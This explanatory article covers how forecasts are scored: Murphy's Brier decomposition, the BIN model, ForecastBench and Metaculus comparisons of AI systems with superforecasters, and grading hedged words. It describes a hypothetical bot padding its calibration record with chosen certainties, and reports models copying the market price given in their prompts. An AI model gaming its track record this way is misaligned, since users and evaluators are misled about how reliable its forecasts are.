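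Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives Murphy's terms more briefly by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same questions. The bot's own forecasts score 0.17. Replacing each forecast with the share of its group that resolved Yes, here 80% or 20%, gives 0.16. Forecasting the overall share, 50%, every time gives 0.25. Calibration error is how much the replacement improves the bot's score (0.17 − 0.16), and discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant one (0.25 − 0.16). The same subtractions work for the logarithmic score or any other.

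The table compares four forecasters on the ten questions.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot: 90% or 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The bot, corrected to 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every Yes, 40% for every No | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

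The forecaster who always says 50% has perfect calibration but the worst Brier score. The one who says 60% or 40% has by far the worst calibration, but ties for the best Brier score and never gives a No a higher probability than a Yes. This second forecaster's predictions are also much easier to improve. Someone who had seen enough of the record could interpret "60%" as "almost certainly" and get nearly perfect forecasts. A constant 50% can't be improved this way because it doesn't distinguish one case from another.

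Binning causes the same problem for Murphy's terms as for the ECE. If the bot had given ten slightly different probabilities, each group would contain one question and the "corrected" forecasts would all be 0% or 100%. The bot's discrimination would then look perfect, and the calibration term would account for its whole Brier score. Wider bins prevent this, but forecasts within a bin then differ from one another, so Murphy's terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, though the terms from Siegert's subtraction still do.

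### The conclave

Paleka and colleagues use a papal election to show that a more useful forecast can be worse calibrated. In their example, there are 100 cardinals and a separate question about whether each will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The success rate is 20% among the front-runners and zero among the others, so the better-informed forecaster is worse calibrated.

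Both proper scores nevertheless favour the informed forecaster. The uniform forecaster's squared errors are 0.99² for the winner and 0.01² for each of the 99 others, which average 0.0099. The informed forecaster's are 0.9² for the winner, 0.1² for each of four front-runners and 0.005² for each of the 95 others, which average 0.0085. The logarithmic scores (higher is better) are further apart:

- uniform: (ln 0.01 + 99 ln 0.99) / 100 = −0.056
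- informed: (ln 0.1 + 4 ln 0.9 + 95 ln 0.995) / 100 = −0.032

In Murphy's terms, the informed forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0005 but gains 0.0019 in discrimination. Its AUC is 0.98, compared with 0.50 for the uniform forecaster.

The informed forecaster could not have looked calibrated on a single conclave. Only one cardinal can win, so the success rate among the five front-runners must be either 0% or 20%, and cannot match the forecast of 10%. Over many conclaves, if the forecasts were sound, a front-runner would win about half the time and the rate would average 10%. Part of the problem is therefore that the test treats one event as 100 separate ones. But even over a longer test, calibration would be a poor way to rank the two forecasters, because both would be well calibrated.

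The calibration penalty also depends on the bins. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* gives an example in which the lowest bin includes forecasts of exactly 10%. With those bins, all 100 of the informed forecaster's probabilities would fall in the lowest bin, and the ECE would be only 0.00025. Raising the front-runners to 10.1% would move them into the next bin and increase the ECE about fortyfold.

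Under a proper score, the informed forecaster can still do worse on some outcomes. If an outsider had won, that forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.0104, worse than 0.0099. The informed forecasts have a better Brier score on average if the chance that one of the five wins is above about 28%.

### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's calibration error combines faults with different causes. A forecaster may set every probability too high, or may react to irrelevant news and move forecasts too far both up and down. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these faults with the BIN model.

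In an example that separates bias, information and noise, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the results should say 25%. One who learns the first result should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and all of that variation comes from information. A forecaster who also learns the first result but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 0% or 60%. Those forecasts are biased because they average 30% instead of 25%. A noisy forecaster hears the results of two tosses, only one of which counts, and takes both as real. This forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts are unbiased because they still average 25%, but much of their variation is unrelated to the outcome.

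Noise can make a forecaster's Brier score much worse. The forecaster who correctly uses the first toss averages 0.125, and the biased one averages 0.13. The noisy forecaster has just as much real information but averages 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 for someone who knows nothing and always says 25%.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden total, Z*, of all the signals that bear on the outcome, including some that don't exist yet. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal total, Z, made from whatever signals they noticed. Then

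- bias = the average of Z − the average of Z*
- information = the covariance of Z and Z* (how far they move together)
- noise = the variance of Z − that covariance.

The model assumes that forecasters turn Z into a probability without knowing about their own bias and noise. It then estimates which values of the three quantities best explain a large set of forecasts and outcomes. In a reliability diagram, bias moves the points up or down, while noise makes the forecasts too extreme and so changes the slope.

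Satopää and colleagues applied the method to a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, using between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison. They estimated that removing all noise would cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about half, and that removing bias or supplying full information would each cut them by about a quarter. Training meant to correct biases worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Superforecasters had more information than untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32), but the largest part of their advantage came from much lower noise (0.28 against 1.02).

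The distinction matters because noise is easy to reduce. A companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. That is a good reason to run a bot five times on each question and combine the answers, as Metaculus does, but averaging can't remove an error that all five runs share.

The estimates depend on the model's assumptions that hidden totals follow a normal distribution and that questions are roughly independent. Satopää and colleagues found in simulations that moderate violations did little harm, but they acknowledge that "noise" could include systematic effects the model misses. No method of this kind can determine whether a particular forecast missed because of bias or noise.

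### Two measurements of AI forecasters

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. Li and colleagues decomposed the Brier score of Anthropic's Claude Opus for two groups of about 1,500 questions each. The older questions had resolved by the end of 2024, when the model's training data could include the answers. The newer ones resolved from mid-2025, mostly after that data ended.

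| Claude Opus | Older questions | Newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

From the Brier score alone, the model seems to have been better at forecasting events it couldn't have read about. The decomposition suggests otherwise. Discrimination fell, as one would expect if the model remembered some of the older outcomes. The score improved because calibration was better and because the newer questions had more lopsided answers, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. (The error ranges for calibration and discrimination overlap between the two groups, so some of the change may be luck.)

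On the newer questions, perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.012. Discrimination was 0.034 out of a possible 0.215, so the model's main weakness was in separating events that would happen from those that would not. These were 2025 models working without search, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Turtel and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 965 questions, with five answers to each, before and after training it to forecast. Before training, its ECE was 0.110 and its AUC was 0.725. After training, the best-calibrated version had an ECE of 0.043 and an AUC of 0.741. A version trained with a different reward had the highest AUC, 0.751, but an ECE of 0.057. Training cut calibration error by about half or more in both versions but only slightly improved how well they ranked events. The difference between 0.043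 and 0.057 is weak evidence about which version is better calibrated, since luck alone could contribute about 0.03 to either figure.

Smaller tests rarely detect differences between systems on these measures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) used Murphy's decomposition to compare five ways of organising AI agents on 100 Polymarket questions. No difference between pairs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

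### What a calibration record can certify

A user can tell from well-calibrated forecasts how many events in a set will happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines forecasts as calibrated on a set of questions if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A company with 100 equally valuable contracts, each with a calibrated 10% chance of failing, can budget for ten failures without knowing which contracts will fail.

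If the contracts differ in value, calibration over the whole set no longer guarantees an accurate estimate of the total loss. Suppose that 90 of the contracts are worth $1,000 each and ten are worth $1 million each. The expected loss based on the forecasts is about $1 million. If the ten contracts that fail are the large ones, the company loses $10 million, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated overall. Höltgen proves that summing expected gains and losses gives the correct total if the forecasts are calibrated separately within each group of outcomes with equal stakes, but a bot's overall calibration record doesn't show whether they are.

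A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual cases. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes a standard example in which outcomes alternate between Yes and No. A forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated, but has missed a pattern that they could have used to predict every outcome correctly.

A forecaster can achieve calibration without understanding why events happen. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) construct procedures that guarantee long-run calibration by choosing each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) extends a related strategy to many versions of calibration and shows that it works whatever outcomes occur.

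A bot that chooses its own questions can use a cruder trick. If only seven of its ten 90% forecasts came true, it can give 90% to twenty things that are certain to happen. Its record at 90% is then 27 out of 30, which is perfect calibration. The Brier score would penalize each of those twenty forecasts by 0.01, while an honest forecast of 100% would have received no penalty. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration alongside the Brier and logarithmic scores, and a reader would need all three to assess a padded record like this.

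## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The bot that padded its record with twenty certainties would also have improved its average Brier score. Easier questions can improve a forecaster's average without any cheating. An AI system from 2024 and one from 2026 have mostly answered different questions, so the newer one may have a better average only because its questions were easier.

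### Why raw averages mislead

Someone who always forecasts the base rate, b, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Such a forecaster can get a better (lower) score than an excellent election forecaster by forecasting only rare events, without knowing anything about individual cases.

Rare events also count for little when a test includes more evenly balanced questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every other question, and scores (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. A second forecaster gives only the base rate for rare events but lowers the score on the balanced questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's average is (0.0475 + 0.15)/2,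 or about 0.1, which is the better result because lower scores are better.

The coin-flip specialist has skill, since a well-calibrated forecaster has to say 82% or 18% instead of 50% to reach a Brier score of 0.15. But perfect foresight of rare events is surely more impressive, and the rare-event specialist ranks lower only because the most they could improve their score on those events was 0.0475. With forecasts like these, the logarithmic score puts the two nearly level, with average penalties of 0.347 for the rare-event specialist and 0.338 for the coin-flip specialist.

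Scores can differ more between topics than between models. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on recent weather questions and 0.205 on sports (lower is better). The overall scores of the four Claude models ranged only from 0.183 to 0.192. Switching from sports questions to weather questions would have improved a model's average about nine times as much as switching from the worst Claude model to the best.

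### Scoring against a reference forecast

The oldest remedy is to measure each forecaster against a reference forecast on the same questions:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference forecast's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. Li and colleagues used a reference that always forecast the overall share of Yes answers, which scored 0.216. Claude Opus 4.1, at 0.183, therefore has a skill score of 0.15. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.234, so its skill score is −0.08, and a user would have done better to ignore it and forecast the same number every time. (That reference is slightly too good, because nobody could have known the exact share of Yes answers in advance.)

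A grader who uses skill scores must still decide how much each kind of question should count. In the example with rare events and coin flips, forecasting the base rates scores 0.149 over all 100 questions, which gives the rare-event specialist a skill score of 0.16 and the coin-flip specialist 0.34. If the grader instead calculates a skill score for each kind of question and averages the two, the rare-event specialist wins by 0.50 to 0.20. Calculating a skill score for every single question and averaging those would be a mistake, because a trivial difference between forecasts can produce an extreme score. For example, if the baseline is a market price of 1% and the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 3% gets a skill score of −8.

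Many graders avoid the problem by subtracting instead of dividing. They define a forecaster's edge as the reference's Brier score minus the forecaster's own. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, proves that when forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by average edge over the market gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. This is because each forecaster's average edge is the same constant minus their Brier score. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems itself, confirmed the result on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Subtracting a reference changes the order only if forecasters answered different questions. Otherwise it just moves the zero point, which can still be useful to know.

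### Metaculus's scores

Metaculus uses one score that compares a forecaster with chance and another that compares a forecaster with other people. Its baseline score is a rescaled logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question it is

baseline score = 100 × log₂(p / 0.5),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a correct forecast of 100% scores 100. A forecast of 70% scores 49 if it was on the right side and −74 if it wasn't. The baseline score makes no allowance for difficulty, so a bot that answers easy questions will still do well on it.

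The head-to-head score compares two forecasters on the same question:

head-to-head score of A against B = 100 × ln(A's p / B's p).

A forecaster's peer score on a question is in effect the average of their head-to-head scores against everyone else who answered it. Suppose three bots gave 80%, 60% and 40% to something that happened. The first bot's head-to-head scores are 29 and 69, so its peer score is 49. The other two bots have peer scores of 6 and −55, and the three peer scores add up to zero. If the question had been harder and each bot had given half the probability, the peer scores would have been the same.

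Peer scores have a different weakness, since they depend on who else took part. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports an average peer score of 14.8 for the site's community forecast, which is very good against the people who use Metaculus. The winning bot in the spring 2026 tournament averaged 18.9, but against other bots, so the two scores don't show that it was better than the community.

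Rankings also depend on how many questions each forecaster answered. Metaculus ranks bots by total score so that a bot can't win by getting lucky on a handful of questions. In spring, one bot averaged 18.3, more than the third-place bot's 16.9, but finished fifth because it had answered fewer questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that one of the site's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which puts it in the bottom half of that group.

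### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench can't rely on peer scores, because its superforecasters and its current AI systems were never in the same contest. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), explain that the benchmark originally used plain Brier scores, which worked while everyone answered the same questions. It now uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For a question from a prediction market, this is

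adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability of Yes, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and m is the market price on the day the forecast was due. This is the edge over the market with its sign reversed, so lower is better and a negative score beats the market.

Questions generated from datasets have no market price. For those, the benchmark assumes that

Brier score = effect of the forecaster + effect of the question + chance,

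and estimates both effects from all the forecasts together. Suppose that in 2024 superforecasters scored 0.10 and model A scored 0.14 on the same questions. In 2026 model A scores 0.10 on a new set, and model B scores 0.09. Model B's raw score is better than the superforecasters' was. But model A hasn't changed, so its improvement suggests that the new questions are easier by 0.04. Model B would probably have scored about 0.13 on the old ones, which is worse than the superforecasters.

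This only works if model A is equally skilled in both years, so that any change in its score comes from the difficulty of the questions. A model with no access to news falls further behind events every month, which could make new questions look harder than they are. This is presumably why ForecastBench drops models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. A comparison can also depend on a long chain of other models. GPT-4.5, the best AI system on the leaderboard in October 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so its position relative to them was extrapolated entirely through other models, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge.

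In the institute's methodology addendum, the same three researchers tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking they knew. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for an absolute version of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. So when question sets differ, plain averages lose a lot of information and the adjustment recovers much of it, at least for simulated forecasters.

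The gap between a real forecaster's score and the market's may vary with the kind of question. A program that forecasts 50% on every question ties with the market on questions priced at 50%, but trails it by about 0.20 on questions the market correctly prices at 95%. Its adjusted score therefore depends mainly on which questions it gets.

Dominus found a milder version of this in 423,396 real forecasts. When the market's Brier score was higher on one question than another, the average forecaster's was higher by only about two thirds as much. Subtracting the market's whole score therefore overcorrects and favours forecasters who got harder questions. The effect is tiny for the superforecasters, whose adjusted market score would move from −0.0173 to −0.0179 after allowing for their mix of questions.

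### The dispute over parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.081 and GPT-4.5's was 0.101. Bastani and colleagues projected from a linear trend that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement because they are more often about novel, one-off events.

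The institute tested whether each leading system differed from the superforecasters in accuracy. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. So the data give no reason to reject equal accuracy, but on their own they aren't strong evidence for it, since a test with too little data will also give a high p-value.

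In its announcement, the institute cautioned that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, that the results could shift as more questions resolved, and that they were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the extrapolation from them grows less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's reply eight days later centred on that last point. The company says at the end of *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It therefore has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection is serious. The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment's forecasters normally work in teams and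 revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the company cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals.

The complaint about teamwork seems like a fair reason to limit the claim. The institute's evidence is about superforecasters who worked separately and whose answers were combined by taking the median. A team that argued and updated its forecasts might well have done better.

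The age of the forecasts is a problem mainly because the 2024 and 2026 results have to be compared indirectly. On market questions, each is measured against the market. According to Dominus, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on 57 questions, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on later ones. Those figures are comparable only if market prices were equally accurate in both periods. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, Cassi's system had a harder task than the superforecasters, and if prices have become less accurate, it had an easier one. Neither side has shown whether the accuracy of market prices changed.

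Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are as novel as the institute suggests. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A database can help a forecaster a great deal with both.

In an earlier survey by the institute, which Good Judgment quotes, one superforecaster also pointed out that with enough AI entries, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." By August 2026, more than 500 entries had enough resolved market questions to test, while the superforecasters had only one entry. The best of the 500 has probably benefited from luck as well as skill, so its true accuracy is probably somewhat worse than its score.

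Part of the confusion came from the scale. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, they had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though none of their forecasts had changed, because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions to every adjusted score before converting it to the Brier Index of Kučinskas and colleagues. That average rose by 37% in four months, which lowered every index. Since the rise affected everyone, it can't explain the change of leader. Cassi's winning entry first appeared ahead on June 29, 50 days after the date in its name. The benchmark makes new entries wait 50 days, so the lead probably changed when a better system became eligible.

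A new round with superforecasters would settle much of this, because people and current systems could answer the same questions. The institute planned one for autumn 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published any results.

### What a statistical tie shows

Metaculus has professionals and bots answer the same questions, so their scores need no adjustment for question difficulty. The table gives the head-to-head score of a team of ten bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. Negative scores mean the professionals did better.

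| Season | Bots' score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

If the professionals gave a probability of 60% to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving it 49%, and a score of −0.26 corresponds to 59.8%.

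For summer 2026, Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This means that if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. A 0.26-point gap with this p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the summer results are consistent with the bots being anywhere from 6 points worse than the professionals to 6 points better.

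The 20-point gap of 2025 is gone, since neither 2026 interval comes near it. Weighting the two 2026 seasons by their precision puts the bots about 1 point behind the professionals, with an interval from roughly 4 behind to 2 ahead. If the professionals still have an advantage on questions like these, it is probably small. There is no good evidence that the bots gained between spring and summer, because a change of 1 point is well within the noise (p = 0.784).

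The p-values from different seasons are not all directly comparable. Metaculus gives a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring, equivalent to about 0.49 two-sided, so comparing the published figure with summer's 0.935 exaggerates how much closer spring came to a significant lead for the professionals. For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported a much stronger result, with a one-sided p-value of 0.00001.

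Metaculus designed this comparison well in other ways. It chooses the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so the team's luck in qualifying doesn't carry over into the comparison. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The professionals can see each other's forecasts and discuss them, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench. Good Judgment approves of how fresh the human benchmark is, though it notes that the questions are all short-term. Its July reply quoted Metaculus's finding that the professionals led "by a large margin", which was no longer true of the spring season.

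The tie is between two teams and doesn't extend to bots in general. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Individual rankings are noisier than the team result, so the drop may be partly luck.

### When the forecaster already has a good forecast

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, an AI system's prompt includes the current market price for each market question. The institute noticed in 2025 that some models were copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. This made it the best AI system on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer models. Good Judgment complained that the July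 announcement didn't mention the problem.

The benchmark runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, which directly shows how much the price helps. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of these forecasts. Without the price, the models' median Brier Index was 51.5, barely above the 50 for always saying 50%. With the price, it was 68.1, but submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. So the price accounted for nearly all of the models' apparent skill, and their adjustments to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

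The superforecasters also saw the market price. One of them wrote in a rationale, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So seeing the price didn't give the AI systems an unfair advantage, but it does change what everyone's score means. On market questions, a forecaster who adds nothing to the market price gets an index of 70.9. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above that baseline and Cassi's system scored 5.7 above it, while three quarters of the leaderboard's entries are at or below it. Dominus suggests that the institute mark the baseline on the leaderboard. This would take almost no work and would stop readers from treating 68 as a respectable score.

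In Dominus's best-known result, 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better, after a correction that should keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged entries. The test used ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare a forecast with the market price on the day the forecast was due. The forecasters saw a price from ten days earlier, so the article isn't quite right to say they lost to the price they were shown. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one, so some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw and still lost to the newer one. The newer price is a reasonable standard for the best entries, since a system with a search tool could have looked it up, but it's a harsh one for a model that had only its instructions.

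The finding that nobody beat the market also needs qualifying. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) did beat it on an ordinary test. Among the 90 or so entries that weren't clearly worse than the market, luck alone would make about two look this good. Dominus argues that these two results should still be taken at face value because other people had named the entries before the analysis began. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but it is much weaker for Cassi's system. The institute named that system in July because it was at the top of the leaderboard, which reflected largely the same scores that Dominus then tested.

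A forecaster can also score worse than the market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose a bot reads local newspapers that traders ignore, but always exaggerates what it finds. Its Brier score may be worse than the market's, yet someone who adjusted the market price slightly towards the bot's forecast would get a better forecast than either. Vaticinus measures this added information by finding the formula that best predicts the outcomes from the market price alone, then the best formula that also uses the AI forecast, and recording how much the average logarithmic score improves.

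The improvement averaged about 0.001, close to nothing, over 370,972 forecasts by language models from 2024 to 2026, once Vaticinus had corrected for the fact that adding any variable improves the fit a little. Newer models did no better than older ones. The average for individual superforecasters was 0.09, equivalent to 9 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. When Vaticinus compared the two groups on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' advantage was 0.087, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

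This is the best evidence so far that people were contributing something the models weren't, but it has two weaknesses. The human figure comes from one round in 2024, and its interval only just excludes zero. The AI figure comes mostly from standard models run by the benchmark itself, many without access to news, and a model without news would be unlikely to improve on a market full of people who read it. Outside teams' systems that do their own research averaged 0.004, though nearly all of that came from a single round. We can therefore infer little from this result about systems like Cassi's.

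The date of the market price also matters here. Vaticinus puts the market's Brier score in the superforecasters' round at 0.131, while Dominus puts it at 0.100 on almost the same questions, probably because Vaticinus used the older price, which the forecasters saw. The superforecasters' median was better than the older price by 0.044 but better than the newer one by only 0.017, so more than half of their apparent edge depends on which day's price the grader chooses.

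When the market is already accurate, even a correct disagreement with it improves a forecaster's score very little. Good Judgment points out that before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was better by less than 0.01. A forecaster who habitually rounded 92% up to 100% would have had the same advantage.

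Whether copying is a fault depends on what the user needs. If they want the most accurate probability available, a system that finds a good market price and repeats it serves them well, and an ordinary Brier score is the right measure. If they can already see the price, they need to know how much the system's opinion would improve their own forecast. Paleka and colleagues suggest building benchmarks for this purpose by giving every system the market's past prices and grading only its edge over them. Many questions that people ask chatbots have no market. For those, the closest figure in the ForecastBench results is the 51.5 that its own models scored without a price, and systems that can search for news should do better.

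## Grading hedged words and ranges

Most chatbot answers about the future contain no number. Asked about next year's housing market, a chatbot might answer, "Mortgage rates will probably come down, and house prices could rise." The grader has to turn "probably" and "could" into probabilities and define what counts as a fall in rates or a rise in prices. Those choices can affect the score more than the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scoring rules.

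### From a sentence to a score

The grader starts by splitting the answer into claims. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, recommends judging each claim separately but reading it in the context of the earlier ones. The mortgage answer makes two claims, or three if "and" implies that cheaper mortgages would cause the rise in prices. The count matters when the grader averages over claims. *Truthful AI* points out that dividing a system's falsehoods by its total number of claims would reward the system for adding many obviously true ones.

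Next, the grader decides what would make each claim true. For "come down", the grader chooses a particular mortgage rate and two dates to compare. Then the grader turns "probably" and "could" into probabilities, or into a spread of probabilities if readers understand the words differently, and applies the scoring rule. If "probably" counts as 75% and the chosen rate falls between the two dates, the first claim gets a Brier score of 0.0625.

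Graders should decide how to interpret hedged words and ranges before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, they may read "house prices could rise" as a successful prediction if prices rose and as a harmless aside if they fell.

### Turning words into numbers

The oldest method is a fixed list that assigns a probability range to each hedged word. Sherman Kent, who for many years led the CIA office that wrote forecasts for the US government, became interested in hedged words after a 1951 report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but colleagues who had approved the same words had meant anything from 20% to 80%. *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent's 1964 essay, set out a scale on which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6.

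A fixed list of probabilities for hedging words is easy to use, and anyone can check how the grader applied it. It works well for writers who have agreed to follow it, but there is usually no such agreement with a chatbot. Lists also assign different ranges to the same word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for 66 to 100%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses it for 55 to 70%, based on a review of how people match such words to numbers. If a "likely" event happens, a forecast graded at the midpoint of the first range gets a Brier score of 0.03, while one graded at the midpoint of the second gets 0.14.

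A grader can instead ask readers what they understand by a word. The usual benchmark is a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, which combined 20 surveys covering 52 expressions. People broadly agreed about most of them but not about "possible", which some took to mean almost no chance and others about 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on how people and AI systems express doubt. It puts the range for "possible" at 17% to 89% and describes effects of context that a survey of isolated words would miss. People read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common, and "possible" deafness sounds more likely than "possible" insomnia even when both are equally common.

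Averaging the answers hides such disagreement, so some researchers fit a distribution to them. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 560 AI-written hedged answers in seven languages. Seven to ten people read each answer and gave the lowest and highest probability it seemed to express. The researchers then fitted a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. The average range for the English answers was 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher probabilities than English speakers did, so translating an answer could change the forecast. A beta distribution can't have one peak near zero and another near 50%, which is the pattern that "possible" produces.

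The last method has an AI judge read the whole sentence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), using 1,622 hedged answers that people had rated from 0 to 100. GPT-5's ratings typically missed the average human rating by about 13.5 points. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human ratings missed by about 7, at almost no cost. But the researchers had kept only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, discarding those far from the average for each level of confidence, so both judges were tested against ratings that agreed with each other much more than the public's would.

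Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which language models gave the same hedge a higher number when they believed the statement it was attached to. An AI judge with access to the outcome might therefore read "likely" as 85% after a Yes and 65% after a No, which would make every forecaster look more accurate than they are. One precaution is to show the judge the hedge without the real claim. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, put each hedge into statements that nobody can verify before asking AI judges how confident the statements sound.

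### How closely AI hedges match human ones

Petridis and colleagues had 19 models assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions, ten times each. The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz, and nearly matched them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people to most of the other expressions. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. So if a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance, a reader will probably take it to mean a lower one.

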